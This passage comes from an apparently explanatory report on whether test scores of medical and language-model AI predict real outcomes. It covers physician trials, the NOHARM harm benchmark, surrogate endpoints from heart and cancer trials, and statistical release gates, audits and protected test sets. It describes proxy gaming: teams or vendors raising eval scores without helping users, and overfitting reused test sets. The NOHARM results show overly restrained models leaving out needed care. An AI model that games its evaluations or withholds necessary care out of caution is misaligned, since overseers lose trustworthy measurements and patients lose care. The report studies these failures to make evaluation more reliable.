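Doctors who had not met the patients judged the model more favourably than the on-site physicians did. Three academic physicians reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, with two reviewers for each patient. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a reduction of 3.6 points, which was not significant. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original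 plan as harmful or the two plans as very different, so the figures do not represent the whole clinic.

Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have known better which patients would keep up a more demanding treatment. Without following the patients, nobody can say which group was right, but a hospital that relied on reviews of written records could have approved a model that the on-site physicians considered nearly useless.

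### Doctors who received planted errors

Health workers who can't tell good advice from bad are at risk when a model is confidently wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether this also applies to doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses. The trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. It was published in *NEJM AI* in May 2026, according to Jan Beger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*.

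Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The control group's recommendations had no errors, while the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model.

Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained the errors. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors.

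These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points after adjustment. An average doctor would then have scored about 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice.

Whether such a model is worth using depends on how often it is wrong and how well doctors do without it. The trial had no group without AI, so suppose doctors would score 75% alone. The model would then raise their average score if it was wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases (10 ÷ 28). For doctors who would score 80% alone, the limit falls to 18%. A test with a single accuracy threshold could therefore pass a model that helps less experienced doctors but makes better ones worse.

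The trial does not show how often this happens in practice. The researchers planted errors in half the cases, and invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. The trial ran in mid-2025 with GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old, though Beger describes it as a current frontier model. The result is mainly about the doctors, and it gives hospitals good reason not to assume that a trained doctor will catch the model's mistakes.

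### Measuring potential harm

A doctor can check a wrong recommendation but may not notice a missing one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts both kinds of error. It has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases and ten variations of each. The cases are based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford.

For each case, the researchers listed possible actions such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions, which gave 12,747 expert annotations. A model makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three rated as severely harmful, or leaves out an action that all three rated as severely harmful to omit.

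The first version of the study tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22.2%. In the revised version, the highest rate was 24.6%. These figures measure potential harm, because no patient received the advice. They also rest on the assumption that a doctor would follow each answer as if it were complete.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors in the first version. Part of this comes from the list of actions, because omissions would have made up 63.9% of severe errors for a program that recommended actions at random. The automated grader also tended to mark an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Even so, a safety test that checks only for dangerous recommendations would miss most of the severe harm as this benchmark defines it.

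Wu and colleagues compared the models with a program that recommended nothing but reassurance. The program made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model. But it made only 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, while the two worst models made about 40 each, because one bad answer can contain several errors. Those two models therefore look safer than doing nothing if the evaluator counts cases with a severe error, but less safe if the evaluator counts every severe error.

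Scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well. The overall safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The LMArena correlation accounts for about 41% of the variation in safety. MedQA scores did not correlate significantly with safety.

Choosing the most cautious model would not have worked either. The researchers measured *restraint*, the tendency to avoid actions of uncertain benefit. Across 177 single models and combinations of models, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. In the first version, the most restrained single model, o3 mini, recommended every highly appropriate action in only 28% of cases, the lowest share of any model. A hospital that kept selecting for restraint would at first get safer models, then models that left out necessary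 care.

### Trials in which AI helped

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in April 2026, in which AI improved doctors' work. Each of 101 physicians wrote management plans for six of the benchmark cases. They used conventional references for two cases, a GPT-5.4 assistant for two, and any resource they liked for the other two, in an order that varied between physicians. The researchers graded all 606 plans with the same rubrics and automated grader they used for the models.

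Access to AI significantly improved the plans' scores. Goh and colleagues obtained a different result in 2024, possibly because this study used a better model, but the two trials also tested different skills. Goh and colleagues studied diagnostic reasoning, while this study scored the completeness and safety of a written plan. An assistant can raise that score by reminding doctors to write down follow-up and counselling they would have arranged anyway. The score is therefore a proxy for the care patients receive, though a closer one than an exam score.

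Many physicians barely used the assistant. The researchers analysed 222 conversations, which came from 72 of the physicians and averaged 1.8 messages. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. This is the reverse of the problem in the planted-error trial, where doctors relied on the model too much. Telling doctors to trust AI less, or more, would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other.

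Trials of AI for specific tasks have come closer to measuring patients' outcomes. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening in more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. But cancer detection is also a proxy, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. The trial later reported cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which the earlier screening may have missed. These were no more common with AI, at about 1.6 per 1,000 women compared with 1.8. This is stronger evidence of benefit than detection alone, but it doesn't show whether AI support reduces deaths.

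A Taiwanese trial with almost 16,000 hospital patients measured deaths directly. Software analysed electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The trial tested the combined effect of the software and the doctors' response to it, which accuracy scores don't measure.

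The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 17%, but the 95% interval ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. A new trial would need about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference in deaths. Few hospitals could run a trial that large before each purchase, and a vendor might release several new versions before the trial finished.

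## When a change in a test score predicts a change in outcome

A hospital could rely on a model's test score if earlier trials had shown that improving the score improves patients' health, even if it can't run a trial of thousands of patients for every new version. Drug researchers have needed this kind of evidence for decades, and one heart trial showed how badly a plausible measure can fail without it.

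### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would prevent deaths. The investigators first tried the drugs on all 2,309 recruited patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients were then randomised to a drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

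| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

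The drugs had already suppressed extra heartbeats, the proxy, in every patient who entered the comparison. A rule that approved drugs on that basis would have approved both, and checking each patient's heart tracing first would not have prevented the deaths.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) as its example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose 4% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of patients with few. If the extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, a drug that stops them prevents no deaths, even though the difference in death rates suggests it would halve them. If the drug also kills 3% of patients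 in some other way, deaths rise from 4% to about 7%. The CAST investigators never established how the drugs caused the extra deaths in their trial.

### Prentice's criteria and their limits

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition in the same year. A measure is a surrogate only if a test for "no effect of treatment on the measure" is also a valid test for "no effect of treatment on the true outcome". Statisticians usually check this with four criteria:

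- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last criterion is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate, Z the treatment and f a probability distribution. It requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The extra heartbeats in CAST met the other three criteria but failed this one, because the drugs affected survival in some way that didn't involve those heartbeats.

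Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) explains why the criteria are hard to use. Researchers want a surrogate because they lack clear evidence about the true outcome, yet to meet the criteria they must first show a treatment effect on that outcome. For the last criterion, they must also prove that no further effect exists, which a non-significant test can't do.

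An earlier fix was to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. In two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with time to progression as the surrogate for survival, the estimate was 134%, which is impossible for a true proportion.

Buyse and colleagues had also tried the ratio of the two effects. In the ovarian trials, the effect on survival was 0.65 times the effect on time to progression, on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who uses this ratio to predict the next drug's effect on survival has to assume that the ratio will be the same for that drug. Researchers can test that assumption with several trials, but not with a single pair of effects.

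### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues proposed an approach in which each trial is a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. *Trial-level surrogacy* is the strength of this relationship. Researchers measure it by the trial-level R-squared, the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain.

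A surrogate can be a strong predictor of which patients will do well, even if a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the outcome. The review *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer. One is the disappearance of all detectable tumour after drug treatment before surgery. Patients who reached it had less than half the risk of relapse or death of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R-squared was only 0.03, so a drug that cleared more tumours did not predictably prevent more relapses. The other surrogate is survival without relapse in one type of early breast cancer, with overall survival as the true outcome. Its trial-level R-squared was 0.85 across eight trials, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Using this surrogate could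 cut the wait for results roughly in half.

The review gives three reasons why a good predictor can fail at the trial level. A treatment may affect survival directly, as the heart drugs did. The patient's general condition may drive both the surrogate and survival. Or doctors may act on the surrogate, for example by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, which evens out survival between the two groups. Buyse and colleagues consider this last reason arguably the most important. It also applies to diagnostic models, whose scores are meant to change what doctors do.

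### Four claims about a language-model evaluation

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Each change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model, corresponds to a drug trial. The surrogate effect is the change in the score on an *eval*, a test of the system's outputs before release. The outcome effect is the difference an *A/B test* would measure by randomly giving some users the old version and others the new one. In the paper's running example, a customer-support assistant, the eval checks whether replies resolve the customer's problem correctly, and the outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without help from a human.

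Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, separates four claims that people make when they call an eval valid.

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge scores individual outputs as people would | Agreement between judge and human labels |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models as people would | Benchmark scores compared with user preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured on the same users |
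| Trial | Changes in the score predict changes in the outcome | Many past changes with both effects measured |

Only the trial-level claim supports releasing a change without an experiment. At the output level, a judge's ratings could match human reviewers' on every reply, and the new version could write better replies, yet just as many customers could call back, perhaps because their promised refunds arrive late. At the cross-system level, a benchmark can rank a strong model above a weak one, as users do, and still not predict whether a new prompt that raises the score by two points will help.

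Schultzberg proves that the unit-level claim, which is Prentice's, can hold perfectly while the eval is useless for the gate decision. In his example, every change raises the score by one or two points and affects users only through the score. But the direction of the score's effect differs from one change to the next, so half of the changes help users and half harm them, whatever the size of the gain. Conversely, score gains can match outcome gains exactly across changes even though Prentice's last criterion fails within each one. In practice, a company usually can't check the unit-level claim, because the eval scores outputs on a fixed set of tasks while the A/B test measures users.

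### The ship, test or kill rule

Schultzberg's gate releases a change ("ship"), rejects it ("kill") or sends it to an A/B test. It releases a change only if the true effect on the outcome has at most a set probability, such as 10%, of being zero or negative. It rejects a change only if the true effect has at most the same probability of being positive.

Calculating these probabilities requires a record of comparable past changes. Assume that their true effects on eval and outcome follow a joint normal distribution and rise together. The record then supplies five numbers: the average eval gain μ_S, the average outcome gain μ_Y, their variances V_S and V_Y, and their covariance C. If the new change has a measured eval gain of x, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error, its predicted outcome gain is

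m(x) = μ_Y + C(x − μ_S)/(V_S + σ²).

The true outcome gain varies around this prediction with variance v = V_Y − C²/(V_S + σ²). With z as the normal quantile for the chosen limit (1.28 for 10%), the rule is:

- release if m(x) ≥ z√v
- reject if m(x) ≤ −z√v
- run an A/B test otherwise.

In Schultzberg's example, past changes raised the eval by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and raised the resolution rate by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The R-squared between the true effects is 0.6, which makes C about 0.465. With a standard error of one point on the new eval, the predicted outcome gain rises by 0.093 points for each point of eval gain, and √v is 0.216. The gate releases a change only if the predicted outcome gain is at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points, which requires an eval gain of at least 2.94 points. It rejects changes that score below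 −3.02 points and tests everything in between.

A change that gains four points on the eval is predicted to improve the outcome by 0.375 points and has about a 4% chance of not helping, so the gate releases it. A change that gains one point has about a 33% chance of not helping, so it goes to an A/B test. The gate releases 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so 20% need no A/B test. About 5% of the releases are mistakes, which is below the limit because most released changes are well above the threshold.

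The savings depend heavily on how strong the relationship is.

| R-squared | Release above | Released | Rejected | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an eval that had an R-squared of 0.9, higher than that of the good breast-cancer surrogate, more than half of the changes would still need testing.

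The rule allows for luck, one of the problems in the earlier example of choosing among 20 candidates. Because dividing by V_S + σ² shrinks the measured gain, picking the best scorer from several independent changes does not raise the risk at a given score. The rule gives no such protection if a team keeps adjusting a change until its score rises, because the result may no longer resemble the changes in the record.

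The limit also applies only to the direction of the effect, not its size. A 5% chance of slightly fewer resolved complaints is a reasonable risk to take for faster releases, but a hospital might refuse a 5% chance of more deaths. It would have to set a lower limit, or weigh the size of the possible harm as well as its probability.

### How noise hides a real relationship

A company can only estimate the effects of its past changes from a finite number of tasks and users, and errors in those estimates make the relationship between changes in test score and changes in outcome look weaker than it is. The observed R-squared is the true R-squared multiplied by the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the share of its observed variance that comes from real differences between changes.

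In the example, the true eval effects have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true outcome effects have a variance of 0.09, and an A/B test with a standard error of 0.3 points adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R-squared of 0.6 would therefore be measured as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that mistook 0.24 for the true R-squared might discard a useful eval.

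In simulations with 200 past changes, subtracting the known error variances before calculating R-squared removed most of the bias. Individual estimates still varied a good deal, and so did the gates based on them. With a limit of 5%, the average error rate among releases was 3.0%, but 13% of the simulated records produced a gate whose error rate exceeded the limit, compared with 20% when there were 100 past changes.

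The correction can also dangerously overstate how well the eval predicts the outcome. If a team measures both on the same user sessions, the same lucky sample can raise both. When the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.5, a true R-squared of 0.6 appeared as 0.98, and the gate released 31% of changes instead of 15%. Records that contain only changes that passed an earlier screen can cause the same mistake. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected R-squared for such a record is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

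### When a judge treats two versions differently

Many evals use a language model as the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions of the system being tested, its mistakes shrink every measured gain by the same factor, which does little harm. Its mistakes do more harm when it is more accurate on one version than the other.

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. The old version produces good outputs 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a true gain of 2.0 points. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points. Now suppose the judge correctly labels only 87% of the new version's good outputs, perhaps because it penalises their style.

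- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% judged good
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% judged good

The measured effect is −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Running more tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The error can also favour the new version, since language models tend to prefer text they generated themselves.

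If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy may differ by up to three points between the versions, a measured effect of −0.25 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. Human reviewers can narrow this range by labelling outputs from both versions, but they would need about 2,000 good outputs from each to estimate a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point. The judge's overall rate of agreement with humans can't replace this comparison, because it can be high even when the judge is slightly stricter on one version.

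### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a news site that ran randomised experiments to see which headlines readers clicked. He used part of the archive, kept one comparison per experiment, and removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, which left 183 tests. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get.

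Both measurements were fairly reliable, at 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. The corrected R-squared was only 0.023. The fitted gate required a 134-point rise in clarity score to release a headline, but the scale ends at 100, so every change went to an experiment.

Releasing nothing is the right behaviour for a gate with a useless proxy, but this was an easy case. Schultzberg deliberately chose an eval that measured clarity when the outcome was clicks, and a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. Because the gate released nothing, the only evidence that its releases stay within the promised limit comes from simulations. He also split the headlines into ten types, but each type had only 9 to 27 comparisons, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within it.

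### How a gate hides its own errors

Once a company starts using such a gate, it measures outcomes only for the changes it sends to an A/B test, and not for those it releases directly, which are the ones that could harm users. Schultzberg proves that the data from the tested changes are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100% among the direct releases.

He simulated a team that learns to raise the score without helping users. Partway through, true eval gains beyond two points began to make the outcome worse. The gate kept releasing about 19 of every 150 changes per period, but 31% of those released were now mistakes, above the promised limit of 10%. A statistical alarm that monitored only the tested changes detected the problem in 1.7% of runs and raised false alarms in 4.7% of runs before the problem began.

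The remedy is a *randomised audit*, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the gate would release without one. The sample represents all releases, so the company can compare its results with the gate's predictions. In the customer-support example, released changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. When the company audited 40% of releases, the same kind of alarm detected the problem in 96% of simulated runs, typically three or four periods after it began, and the company went back to testing every change. Harmful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run.

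That is much better, but 23 harmful releases still went out while the evidence accumulated. Auditing 40% also gives up a good part of the savings, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open. The audits need not delay a release, because they can run alongside it while a small share of users stays on the old version. A company that worries about rejecting good changes can also audit a random share of its rejections. A champion audit applies a similar idea to a fixed set of candidates by checking the true quality of those that a proxy selects.

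### Whether a new model resembles past changes

All of this depends on the next change coming from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper, and his robustness simulations do not test what happens if it fails. They do cover a related problem, where a record mixes different kinds of change.

In one simulation, the eval predicted outcomes well for changes like prompt edits (R-squared 0.72) and hardly at all for changes like a switch of model (0.02). The combined record gave 0.27, which is wrong for both. A gate based on the combined record, with a 5% limit on mistakes, released 9.8% of the model switches, and 10.6% of those releases were mistakes. A gate based only on the record of model switches would have sent all of them to an experiment. If one kind of change tends to lower both eval and outcome and another tends to raise both, the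 combined R-squared can be 0.81 even if it is zero within each kind.

Schultzberg invented these figures rather than measuring real model switches. There are still good reasons to treat a new model generation as a separate kind of change. The judge may score its style of output differently, and it may score well in ways that no earlier model did. But a separate record would take too long to build. A company that replaced its main model four times a year would need 25 years to collect 100 examples, and by then the early ones would be of little use for judging the latest model.

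For the dangers they test for, frontier laboratories can't build a record of how changes in test scores relate to changes in outcomes. Nobody would run an experiment to see whether users of a new version of a model carry out serious attacks more often, and such attacks are too rare for an ordinary A/B test to measure.

Cancer research shows that a valid surrogate can become less reliable as treatment changes. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R-squared of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. In their 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of new treatments given after progression breaking the link between progression and survival.

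Evidence that a proxy has failed doesn't always apply to other patients or drugs either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from heart-attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions. The CAST investigators were more careful with their third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they kept testing it against placebo in a follow-up trial, CAST-II, rather than assuming it was as harmful as the other two.

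### Why hospitals lack the evidence

To learn how a gain in AUROC affects patients' outcomes, researchers would need many trials that compare models with different scores and measure those outcomes. The trials in the previous section don't do this. The Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts compared care with and without one model, so it can't show whether a better-scoring model would have saved more lives. The Swedish mammography trial measured effects on another proxy, cancers found at screening, and on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, but one pair of effects isn't enough to show how effects on one relate to effects on the other.

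Hospitals would need about 3.2 million patients to build a record like the one in Schultzberg's example, which assumes 200 past changes, each measured with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The Taiwanese trial measured the difference in deaths with about that precision using almost 16,000 patients, if its two groups were equal in size. Fewer trials might be enough if the relationship were very strong, but even with 21,480 patients, the breast-cancer analysis with an R-squared of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.00.

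Researchers can get more data points from each trial by treating every hospital in it as a separate unit. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues obtained 50 units from four ovarian-cancer trials this way. In a trial of a diagnostic model, though, every hospital would test the same change. The results could show whether the benefit of that change varies between hospitals, but not whether the next version's higher score would bring any benefit.

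A hospital could instead choose an outcome that needs fewer patients, such as how soon people with sepsis receive antibiotics. It might then show that better scores lead to earlier treatment. It would still need separate evidence that earlier treatment improves survival, because in CAST, reducing extra heartbeats did not improve survival.

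## Validation designs for a more reliable gate

Most hospitals will never have hundreds of past trials from which to learn how much a better test score helps patients, but they can still organise an evaluation so that a misleading proxy does less damage. Ma and Zhao propose that proxies may guide the search for a good candidate, but only true evaluations may support the final decision.

### Keeping proxies out of the final decision

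Ma and Zhao call the two uses of data *proposal* and *certification*. Proposal includes training models and choosing which candidates to test next. Certification includes rejecting candidates, deciding when to stop testing, and reporting which candidate won and how good it is. Under the rule, a vendor could use an AI judge to pick 20 promising versions out of 1,000, but the hospital would have to ignore the judge's scores when choosing among the 20.

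The proof that this is enough starts with a range of plausible values for each candidate's quality, which the evaluator calculates from true evaluations alone. The ranges are wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true values throughout the evaluation. The evaluator certifies a candidate only when the bottom of its range lies above the top of every other range, so if all the ranges are right, the certified candidate must be the best. The proxy can influence which candidates the evaluator tests, but not the random error in the true evaluations. A proxy built to mislead can therefore waste tests, but it can't raise the chance of a wrong certificate above 5%.

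After k true evaluations of a candidate, its range extends on each side of the average result by

σ√((2/k) × ln(π²Nk²/3δ)),

where N is the number of candidates, δ the permitted chance of error and σ the noise in one evaluation. Suppose a hospital compares 20 models, and each evaluation records whether one patient did well with the model in use, so that σ is at most 0.5. With δ at 5%, the range is about ±10 percentage points after 1,000 patients per model and ±3.6 points after 10,000. Separating two models that differ by five points would take about 22,000 patients for each.

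An ordinary fixed-size trial would need only about 900 patients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85%. The stricter method needs more patients because it allows for 20 candidates and lets the evaluator check the results at any time. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, on choosing settings for a machine-learning model, certification took an average of 480,555 evaluations and was correct in all ten runs. A search that recommended settings without certifying them used 340 evaluations.

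Proxies can still reduce the number of true evaluations a search needs. In the same task, a search using a good proxy reached the target quality after 94 true evaluations, compared with 204 for random choice. A deliberately biased proxy slowed the search for most of its length, but the results reported from true evaluations remained valid. Relying on the biased proxy without checking it gave a claimed score of 0.43, while the true score was 0.34.

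Breaking the rule can make an evaluator certain of the wrong answer. Suppose model A detects 60% of infections and model B detects 90%, but an AI judge reverses the two rates. If the hospital counts every run of the judge as a new measurement, a thousand runs will produce narrow ranges around 90% for A and 60% for B. The hospital will then certify A without having confirmed any diagnoses. Ma and Zhao construct a two-candidate case like this in which the wrong choice is certain, because repeated runs of the proxy always give the same result. They don't rule out every use of predictions in certification. For example, an evaluator could measure the judge's errors on confirmed cases and widen the ranges to allow for them.

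The easiest way to get around the rule is to call a proxy a true evaluation. If a hospital certifies a sepsis model on billing codes, it will get a sound conclusion about billing codes, but the theorem doesn't show whether those codes reflect what happened to patients.

### Auditing the winners

Evaluating every candidate is expensive, so an evaluator may want to know whether a proxy can be trusted to choose among them. Checking the proxy's scores on a random sample of candidates is a poor test, because selection favours the candidates that the proxy overrates. Suppose a proxy badly overrates 2% of candidates, and the evaluator picks the top scorer of 20. The chance that the pool contains at least one overrated candidate is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. In the worst case, an overrated candidate wins whenever the pool contains one, so the evaluator has a 33% chance of picking an overrated candidate.

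A *champion audit* measures this risk directly. The evaluator draws a pool of 20 candidates, picks the one that scores best on the proxy, measures its true quality, and repeats with new pools. If 60 winners in a row are sound, the failure rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, since a process that failed 5% of the time would produce such a run only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Reaching the same conclusion from random candidates would require showing that the proxy overrates at most 0.26% of them, which takes about 1,170 checks without a failure.

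Ma and Zhao found that auditing random candidates and auditing selected ones can produce very different results. They trained two predictors with the same method for the same task. One overrated 24.7% of random candidates and the other 25.2%, so a random audit could not have told them apart. But when each chose from pools of 1,000, the first never picked an overrated candidate and the second always did.

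They also estimated how often a new candidate would clearly beat the proxy's winner from another pool. With 120 rounds of testing, this rate had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the quality lost through the predictors' choices. These correlations were higher than those for R-squared in all six conditions. The close relation is unsurprising because the audit imitates the decision it is meant to predict, which is also the reason to use it.

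The number of true evaluations needed depends on what the evaluator wants to guarantee. One option is to guarantee a minimum quality for future winners. With pools of 100 candidates, the evaluator measures 120 winners and takes the 12th-lowest result as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later winners will fall below it. In 12 tests of this method, between 3% and 10% of later winners fell below the floor. Guaranteeing that the winner is close to the best in its pool takes many more evaluations. One simulation with pools of 100 and a permitted failure rate of 10% required at least 5,990. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit could give this guarantee with substantially fewer in the worst case. Their method may also fail to certify a perfect proxy if many candidates are almost equally good.

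A hospital that buys one model from one pool sees only one winner, not 60. Drawing repeated subsets from the same 12 products would not help much, because the same few models would keep winning. Measuring the true quality of all 12 would make the proxy unnecessary. For a fixed list of unrelated candidates, Ma and Zhao prove that a proxy can't reduce the evidence needed to certify the best one, since each candidate needs its own evidence. Auditing 60 winners with trials as large as the Taiwanese one, which had almost 16,000 patients, would take nearly a million patients.

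A regulator or a group of hospitals could combine evidence from many purchases, perhaps using doctors' review of cases as a cheaper substitute for a trial. A developer that constantly generates new candidates is better placed. In the neural-network task, an audited proxy cut the number of true evaluations per certified design about 14-fold compared with random choice over a campaign of 100 designs, counting the evaluations used to train and audit the proxy. A better search without a proxy might have narrowed the gap.

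A vendor could game the audit by submitting ordinary candidates while it runs and candidates tuned to the proxy afterwards. The result therefore holds only until the proxy is retrained or the supply of candidates changes. For pools of 100, a 3% shift in the mix of candidates is enough to make the theoretical guarantee useless, although in Ma and Zhao's tests the failure rate exceeded the limit only when the shift reached about 20%. Repeating the 120-evaluation audit restored a valid guarantee in all 72 cases they tried.

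### Test data that vendors can't learn from

Both methods assume that each true evaluation provides new evidence. This assumption fails when vendors test successive versions on the same test set and adjust each one based on the previous score.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients and a vendor submits 200 sets of random yes-or-no answers. The best will score about 54% by luck. If the vendor keeps the roughly 100 sets that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote for each patient, the score rises to about 60%, because each set is right slightly more than half the time on these patients and the vote adds up those small advantages. On new patients, the vote would still be right half the time.

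The simplest protection is to *sequester* the test data. An independent body keeps the cases, runs each vendor's model on them, and returns only a score. It can also limit each vendor to a few submissions. This costs money, because the body has to collect confirmed diagnoses, run other companies' software and replace cases as practice changes. Sequestering fails if the model runs only on the vendor's servers, since the body would have to send the cases there. Even if the body can run the model itself, a vendor could get round the submission limit by applying under several names, or obtain similar records from the same hospital under another contract.

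*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to answer more questions from the same protected data. The developer asks how a model performs on the protected set, and the system compares that result with the model's result on the developer's own training data. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, the system returns only the training result, so the developer learns almost nothing about the protected cases. If they differ by more, it returns the protected result with random noise added and counts the answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the evaluator needs new data.

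Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler method in *The Ladder*. The evaluator publishes a vendor's best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and changes it only when a new submission beats it by more than that step. Suppose the step is five percentage points and the vendor's first set of random answers scores 49%. The evaluator reports 50%, and still reports 50% whether a later set scores 47% or 52%. The vendor can't tell which sets were lucky, so it can't build the majority vote. The chance that any of the other 199 sets exceeds 55% and changes the report is about 13%.

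The method works because the published score can rise only a few times, at most 20 with a five-point step, which leaves a vendor few ways to adapt its submissions to the test set. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. If every score is published, the majority-vote attack makes the error grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

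The drawback is that real progress can go unrecorded. With a five-point step, an improvement from 85% to 89% would not register. A smaller step is safe only with more test cases. Protecting the data also doesn't fix a badly chosen measure, such as spending, which the cost algorithm used as a proxy for illness.

### Testing a benchmark's assumptions

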